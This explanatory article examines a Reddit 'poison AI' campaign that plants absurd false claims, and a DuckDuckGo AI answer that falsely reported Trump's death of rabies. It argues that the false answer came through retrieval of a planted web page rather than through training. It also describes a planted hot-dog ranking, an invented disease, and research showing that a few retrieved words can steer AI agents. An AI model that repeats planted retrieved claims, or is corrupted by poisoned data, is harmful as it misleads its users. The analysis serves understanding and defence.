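Some people plant falsehoods as a protest against AI. In January 2026, users of the discussion site Reddit created r/poisonai, a forum for absurd claims that they hope AI companies will collect. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that the forum had 46,000 followers by August. The most popular false claim on the forum is that Vice President JD Vance has died of rabies.

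In June, the search engine DuckDuckGo gave users the false answer that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7. Dellinger (2026) reported the answer on June 25 in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* and linked it to the forum.

The falsehood almost certainly entered through retrieval. DuckDuckGo says its Search Assist feature scans the web for relevant pages, writes a short answer from them and links to one or two sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) names the two sources for this answer, a false article from the site WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. The story was also less than three weeks old, so the existing models DuckDuckGo was using from other companies are unlikely to have learned it in training.

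Some accounts of the case nevertheless attribute the error to training. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated summary, gives data poisoning as the cause. But a filter on training data would not have stopped Search Assist from reading the WKNA49 article.

The WKNA49 article also left out most of the signs that the story was a joke. In the Reddit post that AdNews quotes, Vance dies aged 205, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. recommends his bite based on an article that Kennedy wrote in red crayon as a boy. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* quotes the WKNA49 version, in which "sources familiar with the situation" describe the same advice and the crayon article becomes "literature Kennedy produced during his youth". A system that judges pages by style would prefer the WKNA49 version. It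 could still have rejected the claim on other grounds, since news sites around the world would have reported a president's death.

DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked" and fixed the result, and Tom's Guide and AdNews both later found that the claim was gone. But correcting one answer doesn't make the system harder to fool. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research in which as few as 13 words of retrieved text, on a site with user-written content, could often make AI agents repeat spam.

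The campaign's larger aim is to corrupt future models, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. The DuckDuckGo case is not evidence that the campaign has achieved this. Reddit told AdNews that it considers the forum clearly satire and had taken no action against it, so the posts could still reach a training corpus. But ordinary news reports about Trump and Vance would far outnumber them, so the forum would have a better chance of corrupting a model on a subject that few others write about.

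### Invented facts with nothing to contradict them

Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a reporter's account of spending 20 minutes on a web page that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and based the ranking on a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking.

That speed suggests retrieval rather than training, despite the title of Schneier's post. A developer is unlikely to have collected the page, trained a model on it and released the model in a day. An answer that depends on retrieval should change once the page disappears or search finds a correction. The *Columbia Journalism Review* column warns that such material later becomes part of a model's training data, where its source is no longer visible. That can happen, but only if the page enters a training corpus and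 passes the developer's filters.

Chatbots have also described an invented disease as real. This error is more serious than a false hot-dog ranking because a patient might act on it, but the answer alone doesn't show where the chatbot got the claim. No accurate pages exist about a newly invented name, so the first false page can dominate both the search results and any training data on the subject.

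Asking a chatbot about the disease with search switched off would help show whether its answer came from training or from search. A model that still gave details found only in the false pages must have learned them in training, and withdrawing the pages wouldn't remove those details from the model. A vague description would be weaker evidence, because a model can guess plausible symptoms from a medical-sounding name.
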